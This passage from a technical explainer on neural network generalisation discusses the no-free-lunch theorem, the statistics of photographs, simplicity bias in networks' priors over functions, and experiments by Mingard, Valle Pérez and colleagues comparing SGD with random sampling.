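A weaker version of this defence still holds, in which SGD reaches only simple functions when the labels are correct. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, accept that a preference for functions with small norms can be described as a restriction on the class. But the network has that preference in both runs. It presumably ends with a lower norm on correct labels because it can fit those labels well with a lower norm, which agrees with the measurements by Neyshabur and colleagues. The explanation therefore depends on the data, whether one attributes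 the preference to the function class or to SGD.

Regularisation, meaning techniques such as weight decay that are supposed to limit overfitting, does not make capacity an adequate explanation of generalisation either. Without augmentation or weight decay, the small Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. The drop on ImageNet was larger, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but augmentation alone brought accuracy back to 72.95%. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

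Images with random labels still have some structure, because the images themselves are unchanged. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on fresh images from the same collection. The first round of training sometimes helped with the second, and sometimes hurt because the later layers had become too specialised. At least two parts of a data source therefore matter, the inputs and how the labels relate to them.

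### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general result about learning without assumptions about the target function. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a simple version for two labels and no noise. Take a finite set of inputs and any training set *S* that leaves out at least one of them. Choose the target function *f* uniformly at random from all possible labelings of the inputs. Then for every learning algorithm *A*,

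$$\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\text{error of } A(S) \text{ on inputs outside } S\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Three binary inputs are enough to check this by hand. They give eight points, from 000 to 111, and 256 possible labelings. Suppose the training set contains 000 and 011 with label 0, and 100, 101 and 110 with label 1. That leaves 001, 010 and 111 unseen, so eight of the 256 labelings agree with the training data.

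Every training label equals the first digit of its input, so a sensible learner might apply the same rule to the unseen points and predict 0, 0 and 1. The table compares this learner with a contrary learner, which predicts the opposite labels for those points, and with one that always predicts 1.

| True labels of 001, 010, 111 | Mistakes: first digit | Mistakes: contrary | Mistakes: always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
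| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each learner is wrong on 12 of 24 predictions, or 50%. Any other set of predictions gives the same total, because each unseen point has label 0 in four of the labelings and label 1 in the other four. The count is also the same for all 32 ways of labelling the five training points.

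The theorem covers only inputs outside the training set. A learner that memorises the five training points and guesses elsewhere has an error of just 18.75% over all eight points. The result also depends on the error measure. It holds for the share of wrong answers, but Wolpert notes that algorithms differ under squared error. If each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a learner that always predicts 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, while one that always predicts 0 or 1 has 0.5.

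### What the theorem does not show

Choosing the target uniformly from all functions means giving each input a random label. The training labels then carry no information about the labels of other inputs, so no method could learn to predict them better than chance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the uniform distribution as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. Zhang and colleagues came close to creating this situation experimentally when they trained networks on random labels, and the networks' test error of about 90% is what the no-free-lunch theorem implies for ten classes.

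Real tasks do not come from this uniform distribution, and Wolpert never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that the theorems should not be read as an argument for assuming a uniform distribution. They are useful because they show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of targets it is actually applied to.

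The eight-point example can illustrate alignment. Suppose the first-digit rule is correct with probability 0.65, and each of the other seven labelings has probability 0.05. Changing only the probabilities of the targets lowers the first-digit learner's expected error to 20% and raises the contrary learner's to 80%.

Wolpert argues that anyone who recommends an algorithm must justify these probabilities, since just as many distributions favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has given no reason to assume a uniform distribution, or any distribution, over learning problems. They argue only that for any method that maps data alone to predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. This weaker claim requires no such distribution, and it is enough to show that any claim about low error must specify the data.

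### Target, noise and dimension

If most possible targets are unlearnable, the learnable ones must have something in common, possibly low complexity. The rule "the label is the first digit" takes a few words to state for any number of inputs, whereas a typical function of *n* binary inputs can only be stated by listing all 2 to the power *n* labels. Batterman and Woodward cite a calculation by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick that for *n* above 260 the list would need more bits than there are atoms in the universe. A network of feasible size can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of all functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, conclude from the random-label experiment that trained networks must favour functions that generalise well on structured data.

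Label noise sets a minimum error that no architecture can beat. If someone replaces a fifth of CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, a tenth of the replacements happen to be correct, so 18% of the labels are wrong. Even a perfect classifier then disagrees with 18% of new labels that contain the same noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that an interpolating model has zero training error, so its generalisation gap is at least 18 points, however many training examples it has. A large gap on a noisy dataset may therefore be due more to the labels than to the network.

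Inputs near the boundary between classes also make learning harder, even when every label is correct. Batterman and Woodward note that this is less of a problem with photographs, because few show something halfway between a cat and a dog.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but neighbouring pixels are so similar that far fewer would describe most of the variation between images. Intrinsic dimension matters because the number of regions a learner has to get right grows exponentially with it. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 100 regions in two dimensions and ten billion in ten.

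Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, turned this into a measure of how much inductive bias a task requires. They start with a very broad set of functions, keep those that fit the training data, and find the fraction of these that also generalise to the desired accuracy. The required bias is the negative logarithm of that fraction. In the eight-point example, one of the eight remaining labelings is correct, so a perfect score requires 3 bits. If one mistake is acceptable, four of the eight qualify and 1 bit is enough.

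For real datasets, Boopathy and colleagues approximated each class as a separate sphere and estimated its dimension from the data. The required bias grew exponentially with the dimension but only polynomially with the level of detail in each dimension. The required bias was lowest for MNIST, higher for CIFAR-10 and highest for ImageNet. Adding random noise to the inputs can increase it dramatically, since noise varies in every direction. The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers, because the numbers depend on the initial set of functions and on the sphere approximation, and the researchers were aiming for general trends.

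### The statistics of photographs

Batterman and Woodward examine photographs in more detail, starting with a study from 1994 in which Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. Ruderman and Bialek measured how much of the contrast lay at each spatial frequency *k*. Low frequencies correspond to large features such as tree trunks, and high ones to details such as leaves. The power at frequency *k* followed

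$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = 0.19$$

where *A* is a constant. Doubling the frequency divides the power by about 3.5, whatever the starting frequency. When they averaged the pixels in ever larger blocks, up to 32 by 32, which has much the same effect as zooming out, the distribution of contrast kept its shape. Ruderman later reduced every pixel to pure black or white, and η only moved to 0.20.

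Ruderman explained the pattern with a model in which cardboard cut-outs, each painted a single shade of grey, fall on top of one another at random. Two pixels in the same cut-out have the same brightness, and pixels in different cut-outs are unrelated. The correlation between two pixels therefore depends only on the probability that they belong to the same cut-out. If the apparent sizes of the cut-outs follow a power law, so does the correlation. Real photographs are also smooth within objects and change abruptly at edges, at every scale.

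The pattern also appears outside woodland. Batterman and Woodward describe work by Levi and Oz on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other datasets. Levi and Oz ranked the directions in which a dataset's images vary, from most variation to least. Apart from the largest and smallest values, the variance along the *i*th direction fell roughly as $i^{-1-\alpha}$, with α at most 0.5. For pure noise, with no correlation between pixels, the variance was about the same in every direction.

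Batterman and Woodward conjecture that networks do well on photographs because SGD favours smooth functions and photographs are smooth. The argument is missing a step, because neither kind of smoothness implies the other. In a smooth photograph, brightness changes little from one pixel to the next, while a smooth classifier gives similar outputs for similar images. A small norm is also not a reliable sign that the method suits the data. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST perfectly with a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between images, and chose the solution with the smallest norm. When they first passed the images through a filter that picks out edges and textures, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

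Their broader claim, that networks exploit the correlations in images, has better support. It implies that success on photographs may not carry over to data without such correlations, and they give tables as an example. Success may not even carry over from one set of photographs to another. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) argues that convolutional networks can score highly by using superficial cues when the training and test images share the same statistics. In its experiments, training on images with more varied frequency statistics closed the generalisation gap.

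### The same inputs with a different task

Generalisation cannot be judged from the statistics of the inputs alone, because the same inputs can have labels that are easy or impossible to predict. Among the eight points above, each unseen point differs in exactly one digit from three of the training points. Suppose a learner gives each unseen point the majority label of those three neighbours. If the true label is the first digit, its error on the three unseen points is 0%. With the same inputs, training points and learner, the error is 100% if the true label is parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s is odd, because changing any digit reverses the label.

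Parity also has a short description, so a simple target does not guarantee success. Success depends on whether the learner's assumptions suit the target. Voting among neighbours assumes that similar inputs have the same label, which is true of most neighbouring pairs under the first-digit rule but of none under parity.

Photographs offer a more realistic comparison. Batterman and Woodward argue that dividing an image into objects requires only knowing how the brightness of two pixels is related, since nearby pixels of similar brightness probably belong to the same object. Telling a dog from a cat requires relations among three or more pixels. They and the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch tested the idea on MNIST digits in pure black and white. For each digit, they mapped how often two pixels a given distance apart were both white, and then how often a third pixel at a fixed offset was also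 white. The three-pixel maps distinguished the digits much better.

This comparison was visual and did not include a classifier's error rate. The power law in the datasets also does not show that relations among more than two pixels matter, although Batterman and Woodward take it as a sign that they do. Levi and Oz found the same kind of power law in the variance of artificial noise they generated with correlations only between pairs of pixels. Better evidence comes from Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, who trained networks on artificial copies of CIFAR-10 that preserved progressively more of its statistics. Their results suggest that networks use averages and pairwise relations early in training and more complex relations later.

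"Images" is too coarse a name for a data type because the type includes the task. A claim that an architecture generalises well on photographs should also include what the network has to predict about them.

### When the data need not be named

Learning theory offers guarantees that hold for every data source, as long as the capacity is small compared with the number of examples. For example, if a class contains only two functions, the first-digit rule and its opposite, and there are 50,000 training examples, the finite-class formula shows that the gap is at most 0.7 percentage points with 95% probability. This is true for photographs, tables and random labels alike, provided that training and test examples are independent draws from the same source.

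A claim of low error has to name the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the theory limits how much worse the chosen function is than the best one in the class, but whether the best one has low error depends on the data.

Wolpert also showed that a small VC dimension, a large training set and a low training error do not together make a low error on unseen inputs probable. This is compatible with the guarantee because the two results address different questions. Suppose a learner has a single fixed rule and the labels are random. The rule will match 20 training labels about once in a million attempts, and when it does, it is still wrong on half of the unseen inputs. This rare event is part of the small probability of failure that the guarantee allows. Wolpert asks what error to expect once the match has happened, which depends on how plausible random labels were to begin with.

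For large networks, whose capacity is too great for a useful bound, even a claim about the gap has to specify the data.

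## How strongly do neural networks favour simple functions, and what does that do to their errors?

A network computes some function as soon as its weights have values, even random ones. By drawing the weights many times and recording which functions come up, researchers can find out what an architecture favours before it has seen any data. The probability that a random draw produces the function *f* is the architecture's prior over functions:

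$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}[N_\theta = f]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here θ stands for all the weights and *p(θ)* for the distribution they come from. The bracket equals 1 if the network with weights θ computes *f*, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody can estimate *P(f)* for photographs by counting how often each function comes up, because no function would ever come up twice. Researchers therefore use small problems. In lecture slides, the physicist Ard Louis, a co-author of Mingard's, gives the example of a doctor who decides whether to send a patient to hospital after asking seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has a fever or is over 50. There are 128 possible sets of answers, and a function assigns a decision to each. Listing the decisions in a fixed order turns the function into a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Functions with yes-or-no inputs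 and outputs are called Boolean.

If all these functions were equally probable, 100 million random draws would almost certainly give 100 million different functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found that some come up again and again. They drew up to ten billion sets of weights for a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, then ranked the functions by frequency. The probability of the function at rank *r* was close to

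$$P(r) = \frac{1}{128 \ln 2 \times r}$$

This formula, which has no adjustable constants, gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% per draw, and the rarest is less probable by a factor of more than 10³⁸. Ten billion draws are enough to check only the most probable functions, so the formula's values for the rest are extrapolation. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference to the curve.

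### Simple functions come up most often

The top-ranked functions were simple. The standard measure of a string's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print 128 zeros, but a program for a typical series of 128 coin flips has to contain the whole series.

No algorithm can compute *K* for every string, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a proxy, Lempel-Ziv complexity. To calculate it, they split each string into words, starting a new word when the current one no longer repeats earlier material. For strings of 128 digits, the complexity is seven times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. The string 010101… splits into three words (0, 1 and a long repetition), so its complexity is 21. Strings of all zeros or all ones have a complexity of 7 by definition.

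*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports complexity values of up to 179 for random strings, although 128 bits are enough to write out any of them in full. These values therefore rank functions by simplicity but are not literal program lengths.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared their results with a general upper limit on probability:

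$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on *f*. The limit comes from encoding each function according to its probability. Anyone who knows the architecture could in principle calculate *P(f)* for every function and give each one a code word of about log₂(1/*P(f)*) bits, so probable functions get short ones. A program containing a description of the architecture and the code word for *f* can then print *f*. The complexity of *f* therefore cannot be much more than log₂(1/*P(f)*) plus the length of that description, so a very probable function must be simple.

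The limit is informative only if the architecture has a short description and many settings of the weights produce the same function. Neural networks meet both conditions. The argument proves that any function much more probable than others is simple, but not that such functions exist. Valle Pérez and colleagues established by experiment that they do.

The limit is based on a theorem by Leonid Levin about random programs on a universal computer. In that setting, the probability of an output is within a constant factor of 2 to the power −*K*. For neural networks, this probability has only an upper limit, and *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) points out that many simple outputs fall far below it. The comparison with Levin's theorem has led some researchers to liken neural networks to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts by giving more weight to shorter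 programs. The likeness is only partial, because no computable method can learn every computable pattern, as Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff induction* (2026).

Mathematicians can derive the preference exactly for a perceptron, a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a perceptron with random weights and no constant term is equally likely to produce any number of 1s among its outputs across all possible inputs. Far more functions have an even mix of 0s and 1s than a lopsided one, so each lopsided function gets a larger share of the probability on average. Lopsided functions are also simple, since one can describe them by listing the few exceptions. The paper also proves that this preference gets stronger with each additional layer in infinitely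 wide ReLU networks.

More recent work supports the view that neural networks favour simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a prior sharply skewed towards simple functions as a recurring theme in studies of large networks. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) considers the size of trained weights and argues that keeping their norm small already strongly favours functions with short programs.

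### Weakening the preference

These findings show that networks favour simple functions, but not that this preference is why they generalise. Ordinary networks all have much the same preference, so some other property they share could be responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore looked for a way to change the preference while keeping the architecture and size fixed.

The researchers used a fully connected network with seven inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 units. According to a formula in the 2019 work on perceptrons, a ten-layer network needs only about 15 units per layer to compute every function of seven inputs, so this network had more than it needed. The activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The researchers drew the weights from a normal distribution, varied its standard deviation, σ_w, from 1 to 8, and used 100 million draws to estimate the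 prior.

When the weights are small, most units operate on the nearly straight middle part of the curve, and similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. When the weights are large, most units are close to −1 or 1, and a small difference between two inputs can flip some units from one to the other. The next layer amplifies that difference, and after ten layers the outputs for similar inputs may be almost unrelated. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. The 2023 preprint of the study shows that, in the limit of infinite depth, width and weight scale, the outputs for different inputs are independent and every function is equally probable.

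At σ_w = 1, the prior was almost identical to that of a ReLU network. It flattened as σ_w increased, but even at σ_w = 8 it was far from uniform. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The average function's probability is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of around 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and 100 million draws would almost certainly not include it.

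### Errors on simple and complex targets

To measure the effect on test error, Mingard and colleagues chose target functions of varying complexity and trained 1,000 networks on each, starting from different random weights. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs, chosen at random, until its training error was zero, then tested it on the other 64. They compared the networks with an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all the functions that fit the training examples.

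There are 2⁶⁴ such functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹. The unbiased learner was wrong on half of the test inputs whatever the target. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 did much better than the one with σ_w = 8. This advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex ones.

With σ_w = 1, the most common learned function was usually simpler than the target, whereas with σ_w = 8 the learned functions were usually more complex. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly and had the same number of weights, so nobody could have predicted from training error or parameter count which would do better.

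Simple targets may look easier to learn than they are because of how the researchers generated them. They shuffled strings containing a chosen number of 1s, and the least complex results tended to have very few 1s or very few 0s. If only four of the 128 labels are 1, a learner that always answers 0 has an error of about 3%. Low error on such targets could therefore reflect a preference for functions that nearly always give the same output, rather than for simple functions in general.

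Further tests in the preprint address this problem with evenly balanced targets, using five inputs, which give 32 points, and 16 training examples. One target, 0011 repeated eight times, labels each input with its second-to-last digit. The network with σ_w = 1 could learn it. Another, 1001 repeated eight times, labels an input 1 if its last two digits are equal. This rule also has a short description, but it never appeared in 100 million random draws, and the network generalised less well on it. The network did worse than chance on parity. With seven inputs and 100 training examples, networks did well on both the equal-digits rule and parity.

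Test error therefore depends on how probable the architecture makes the target function, and the function's simplicity is only a rough guide to that probability. A simple function can still be very improbable, because the simplicity bound sets only an upper limit on a function's probability.

The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to these networks. As Louis explains in an article for the University of Oxford, their average performance over all Boolean functions is no better than random guessing. They do better than chance on simple functions and very slightly worse than chance on complex ones, which are so numerous that the small losses offset the gains.

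### Why a strong preference can still be too weak

A network that favours the simplest functions by a factor of 10²⁵ can still overfit, because complex functions outnumber simple ones by an even larger factor. There are 2ᴷ programs of *K* bits, and the number of functions of complexity *K* grows at about the same rate. Only about half of all strings can be shortened by one bit or more, and about a quarter by two or more.

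The probability that a random draw gives some function of complexity *K* is the number of such functions times the probability of each. The table compares two priors, leaving out a constant factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| | *K* = 50 | *K* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 2⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Each function, if *P(f)* falls as 2^(−*K*) | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| All of them together | 1 | 1 |
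| Each function, if *P(f)* falls as 2^(−*K*/2) | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| All of them together | 2²⁵ | 2⁵⁰ |

A prior of 2^(−*K*) cancels the growth in the number of functions as complexity *K* increases, so the total probability is the same at every level of complexity. With a prior of 2^(−*K*/2), a function of complexity 50 is still about 34 million times (2²⁵) as probable as one of complexity 100. But there are so many more functions of complexity 100 that together they are about 34 million times as probable as all those of complexity 50.

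Mingard and colleagues measured this total probability and found that it was nearly constant across complexity for the network with σ_w = 1 but rose steeply with complexity for the one with σ_w = 8. Their estimate of 10²⁵ is about 2⁸³, which over 128 bits of complexity corresponds very roughly to a prior of 2^(−0.65*K*).

Training data rule out most functions, but may leave too many to identify the target. A function unrelated to the target matches 64 binary training labels by luck with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Suppose there are 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*, and the prior gives each a weight of 2^(−*K*). A target of complexity 30 then has a weight of 2⁻³⁰. At each level of complexity, the unrelated functions that happen to fit have a total weight of 2^*K* × 2⁻⁶⁴ × 2^(−*K*) = 2⁻⁶⁴, which adds up to 2⁻⁵⁷ over 128 levels. The target outweighs all of them combined by a factor of about 134 million.

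If the prior falls as 2^(−*K*/2), the target's weight is 2⁻¹⁵. At *K* = 128, the unrelated functions that fit the training data have a total weight of 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻⁶⁴ × 2⁻⁶⁴ = 1, more than 30,000 times that of the target. A network that produced functions in these proportions would nearly always fit the training data but do no better than guessing on the test set.

This calculation is idealised because it ignores functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs, but it suggests that the cancellation does not have to be exact. Mingard and colleagues emphasise, however, that it is exact in ordinary networks. With 64 examples, a target of complexity 30 outweighs the unrelated functions as long as the prior falls faster than about 2^(−0.65*K*), which puts the network with σ_w = 8 near the borderline. With 100 examples, the prior only has to fall faster than about 2^(−0.3*K*). In the preprint's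 experiments, increasing the training set from 32 to 100 examples also made more difference to the networks with weaker preferences for simple functions.

### Predicting the outcome from the prior

Raising σ_w also changes how training proceeds, so the higher test error might have had nothing to do with the prior. Mingard and colleagues tested this by predicting the results of training from the prior and the data alone:

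$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,\langle(1-\epsilon(K))^m\rangle$$

The left side is the probability that a network trained on *m* examples ends up with a function of complexity *K*. On the right, *P(K)* is the total prior probability of functions with that complexity, and the other factor is the probability that a function with error ε matches all *m* training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs matches 64 random examples about 0.12% of the time. The researchers averaged this factor over the five functions with the lowest error at each complexity.

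The factor for the data is the same for both networks, so any difference between the predictions for them comes from the prior. The predictions captured the main features of what 1,000 trained networks had learned, for targets of different complexity and training sets of different sizes. Using one function or 50 in the average, instead of five, made little difference. For the predictions to match trained networks, SGD must also find functions in roughly the proportions that random sampling would, which is a separate empirical question.

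ReLU networks are a useful control because raising σ_w hardly changes their prior. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers report that ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, still generalised well at larger σ_w. One would expect this if the prior is what matters.

With squared-error loss, however, test error increased with σ_w for ReLU networks too, even though their prior barely changed. The researchers attribute this to the scale of the last layer, which matters more when the network has to match particular numbers. Because the weight scale can affect test error without changing the prior, the cross-entropy results are better evidence of the prior's effect on test error.

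### A ceiling on complexity

Classical theory recommends limiting capacity, and Mingard and colleagues tested the effect of doing so directly. They built a learner that discards every function above a chosen complexity limit, and trained it on 100 of the 128 inputs. The 28 test inputs can be labelled in 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways, few enough to check every one, remove those that exceed the limit and average the error of the rest. They also trained thousands of neural networks to zero training error and discarded those whose learned functions exceeded the limit.

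If the ceiling was below the complexity of the target, the learners usually could not fit the training data. Test error was lowest when the ceiling equalled the target's complexity. As the ceiling rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew in a straight line, as classical theory predicts. For functions with zero training error, the finite-class bound has a tighter form, in which |*H*| is the number of functions that the ceiling allows:

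$$\epsilon \le \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Each additional bit of complexity doubles |*H*|. With 100 examples, it therefore raises the limit on the error by about 0.7 percentage points.

For the network with σ_w = 1, however, raising the ceiling further above the target's complexity made little difference, because the network hardly ever produced the complex functions that the higher ceiling allowed. In 10,000 runs, it never produced a function with a complexity much above 70. The network with σ_w = 8 never produced one with a complexity much below 70, and according to the preprint, its errors could be as large as those of the unbiased learner.

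This explains how high capacity can be harmless. All three learners could represent the same functions, but only the one with a strong bias towards simple functions did well without a ceiling on complexity. Choosing the best ceiling also requires knowing the target's complexity in advance, which this learner did not require.

### Photographs

Mingard and colleagues then trained fully connected tanh networks, with 200 units per layer and up to ten layers, on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. As with simple Boolean targets, test error increased with σ_w and, in the chaotic regime, with the number of layers.

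Lempel-Ziv complexity does not suit functions of images, so the researchers used the critical sample ratio, which is the share of images for which a slight change to the pixels can change the classification. A high ratio means many images lie close to a boundary between classes, which is typical of a complicated function. In 20,000 random draws of the weights, networks with σ_w = 2 produced functions with high ratios much more often than networks with σ_w = 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues had already found a similar preference for simple functions in a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where labellings with lower ratios were more probable.

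In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues randomised a quarter or half of the labels of 1,000 MNIST training images, which made the target more complex. The networks with the stronger preference for simplicity had a clear advantage on the correct labels, but the advantage shrank as the share of random labels grew.

The evidence from photographs is weaker than that from Boolean functions. With photographs, there are too many possible functions for the researchers to predict the outcome of training from the prior, so they could not rule out that large weights raise test error in some other way. They rely on the similarity between their results on photographs and on Boolean functions.

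### What the referees disputed

One of the journal's referees recommended rejection throughout the review, calling seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units "extremely unrealistic" and judging the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 not solid enough. Mingard and colleagues compared their approach with the Ising model in physics, which leaves out most details of real magnets but still captures how magnetism arises. They pointed out that their network could represent all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions and could easily overfit, so it still presented the puzzle they wanted to explain. Calculations for infinitely wide networks had given similar results, which suggests that 40 units per layer were not too few.

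The referee was not persuaded, and the researchers then added a test with 128 binary inputs. Ordinary networks generalised on simple functions but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger σ_w did not generalise on either. The smaller problem had a weakness, because its training sets contained from a quarter to more than three-quarters of all possible inputs. The new test addresses this, since 128 binary inputs have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible combinations and any training set covers almost none of them, as with photographs.

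Another referee doubted that the question was still open. Very wide networks behave like kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between inputs, and theorists can already calculate the test error of kernel methods. This error is low when the target combines a few of the patterns that the kernel weights most heavily. Mingard and colleagues replied that such calculations give the error for a particular kernel and target but do not explain why the kernel so often suits the target. They argued that an explanation also has to consider the functions that a network could have learned but did not. The referee accepted this and recommended publication.

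The same referee asked about weight scales below 1, which the researchers had left out. In the added tests, the total probability stayed roughly flat across complexity for σ_w below 1, and tilted noticeably towards complex functions only from about 1.5. The result for σ_w = 1 therefore does not depend on a finely tuned setting.

With small Boolean problems, researchers can choose the target's complexity, test a network on every input it wasn't trained on and compare the function it learns with all the alternatives. Experiments on these problems are therefore good evidence that a preference for simplicity can prevent overfitting, and that a somewhat weaker preference may not. They cannot show how much of a large model's performance comes from this preference. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other inductive biases, which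 arise during training. Louis adds that their findings are too broad to fully explain why one architecture does better than another on a given kind of data. Symmetries may be part of that explanation. For example, a convolutional network treats an object similarly wherever it appears in an image.

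## Does the preference for simple functions come from the architecture or from training?

The prior over functions predicts what trained networks do only if SGD finds functions in roughly the proportions that random sampling would. In that case, the architecture largely determines what a network learns, and SGD is just a fast way to find weights that fit the data. Otherwise, part of the inductive bias comes from training. A researcher who trains two architectures with the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) is comparing two combinations of architecture and optimiser, and a different optimiser might reverse their ranking by test error.

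The most direct test avoids gradient descent. Researchers draw all the weights at random, keep the network if it fits every training example, and otherwise draw again. This method, called Guess and Check, accepts any weights that fit, so any success on new data comes from the architecture and the distribution from which the weights are drawn. According to the volume hypothesis, the method should generalise well, because among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that generalise badly.

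The difficulty is the number of draws needed. An unrelated function matches 16 binary labels by chance about once in 65,000 draws, and 32 labels about once in four billion.

### SGD and random sampling on the same data

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues replaced most of this search with a calculation. Infinitely wide networks with random weights follow a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that a formula can adjust to fit training data. They drew a million functions from the adjusted distribution. They also used SGD to train a million real networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, to tell odd from even MNIST digits, stopping when a network made no errors on the 10,000 training images.

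Each function was identified by its labels for the same 100 test images, which allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ labellings. Only 913 labellings appeared in both samples, but they accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of labellings made up 90% of each sample. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling, so SGD did not generalise better. The two methods also agreed fairly well for convolutional networks on FashionMNIST and for a recurrent network on film reviews.

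Their explanation is that some functions occupy regions of weight space many orders of magnitude larger than others, and that SGD is more likely to reach a larger region. This tendency should be weaker when the regions differ less in size. When the researchers randomised a fifth of the training labels, the labellings that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the random draws, but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. SGD's test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for random sampling. The close match therefore depends on clean labels. The Gaussian process also only approximates networks of finite width.

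In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained real networks with several gradient-free optimisers, including Guess and Check. With few training examples, the only setting where these methods are practical, test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. They concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

### Tracing the bias to components

If the bias is in the architecture, changing the architecture should change it. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this on untrained networks with random weights. They gave the networks a regular grid of two-dimensional inputs and drew the outputs as a grey-scale image, which looks smooth if the function is simple and like static if it is complex. They measured complexity by the frequencies of the waves that add up to the image, the order of the polynomials that add up to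 it, and its Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures correlated closely.

Virtually all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and weight scale. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose dramatically with both, which fits the earlier experiments with large weights in tanh networks. Other components mattered too:

| Component | Effect on the complexity of untrained networks |
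|---|---|
| Residual connections (shortcuts around a layer) | Lower it to near the minimum for every activation function |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling a layer's values to a standard range) | Removes the effect of weight scale |
| Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does | Raises it, even with ReLU |
| Width | None |

An untrained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, showed a similar pattern. Teney and colleagues used it to generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, with new random weights for each. The sequences were fairly compressible. They were more compressible when ReLU replaced the model's usual activation function, and less compressible with tanh or sine.

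These differences carried over to networks trained by gradient descent. In one task, a network received several integers from 0 to 15 and had to tell whether the remainder of their sum divided by *M* was in the lower half of the possible remainders. The smaller *M* is, the more often the answer changes as the sum grows. ReLU networks fitted the training data for *M* = 10, 7 and 4 but generalised only for 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised on all three if the researchers multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant. Others failed whatever the constant, so the right level of complexity did not guarantee generalisation.

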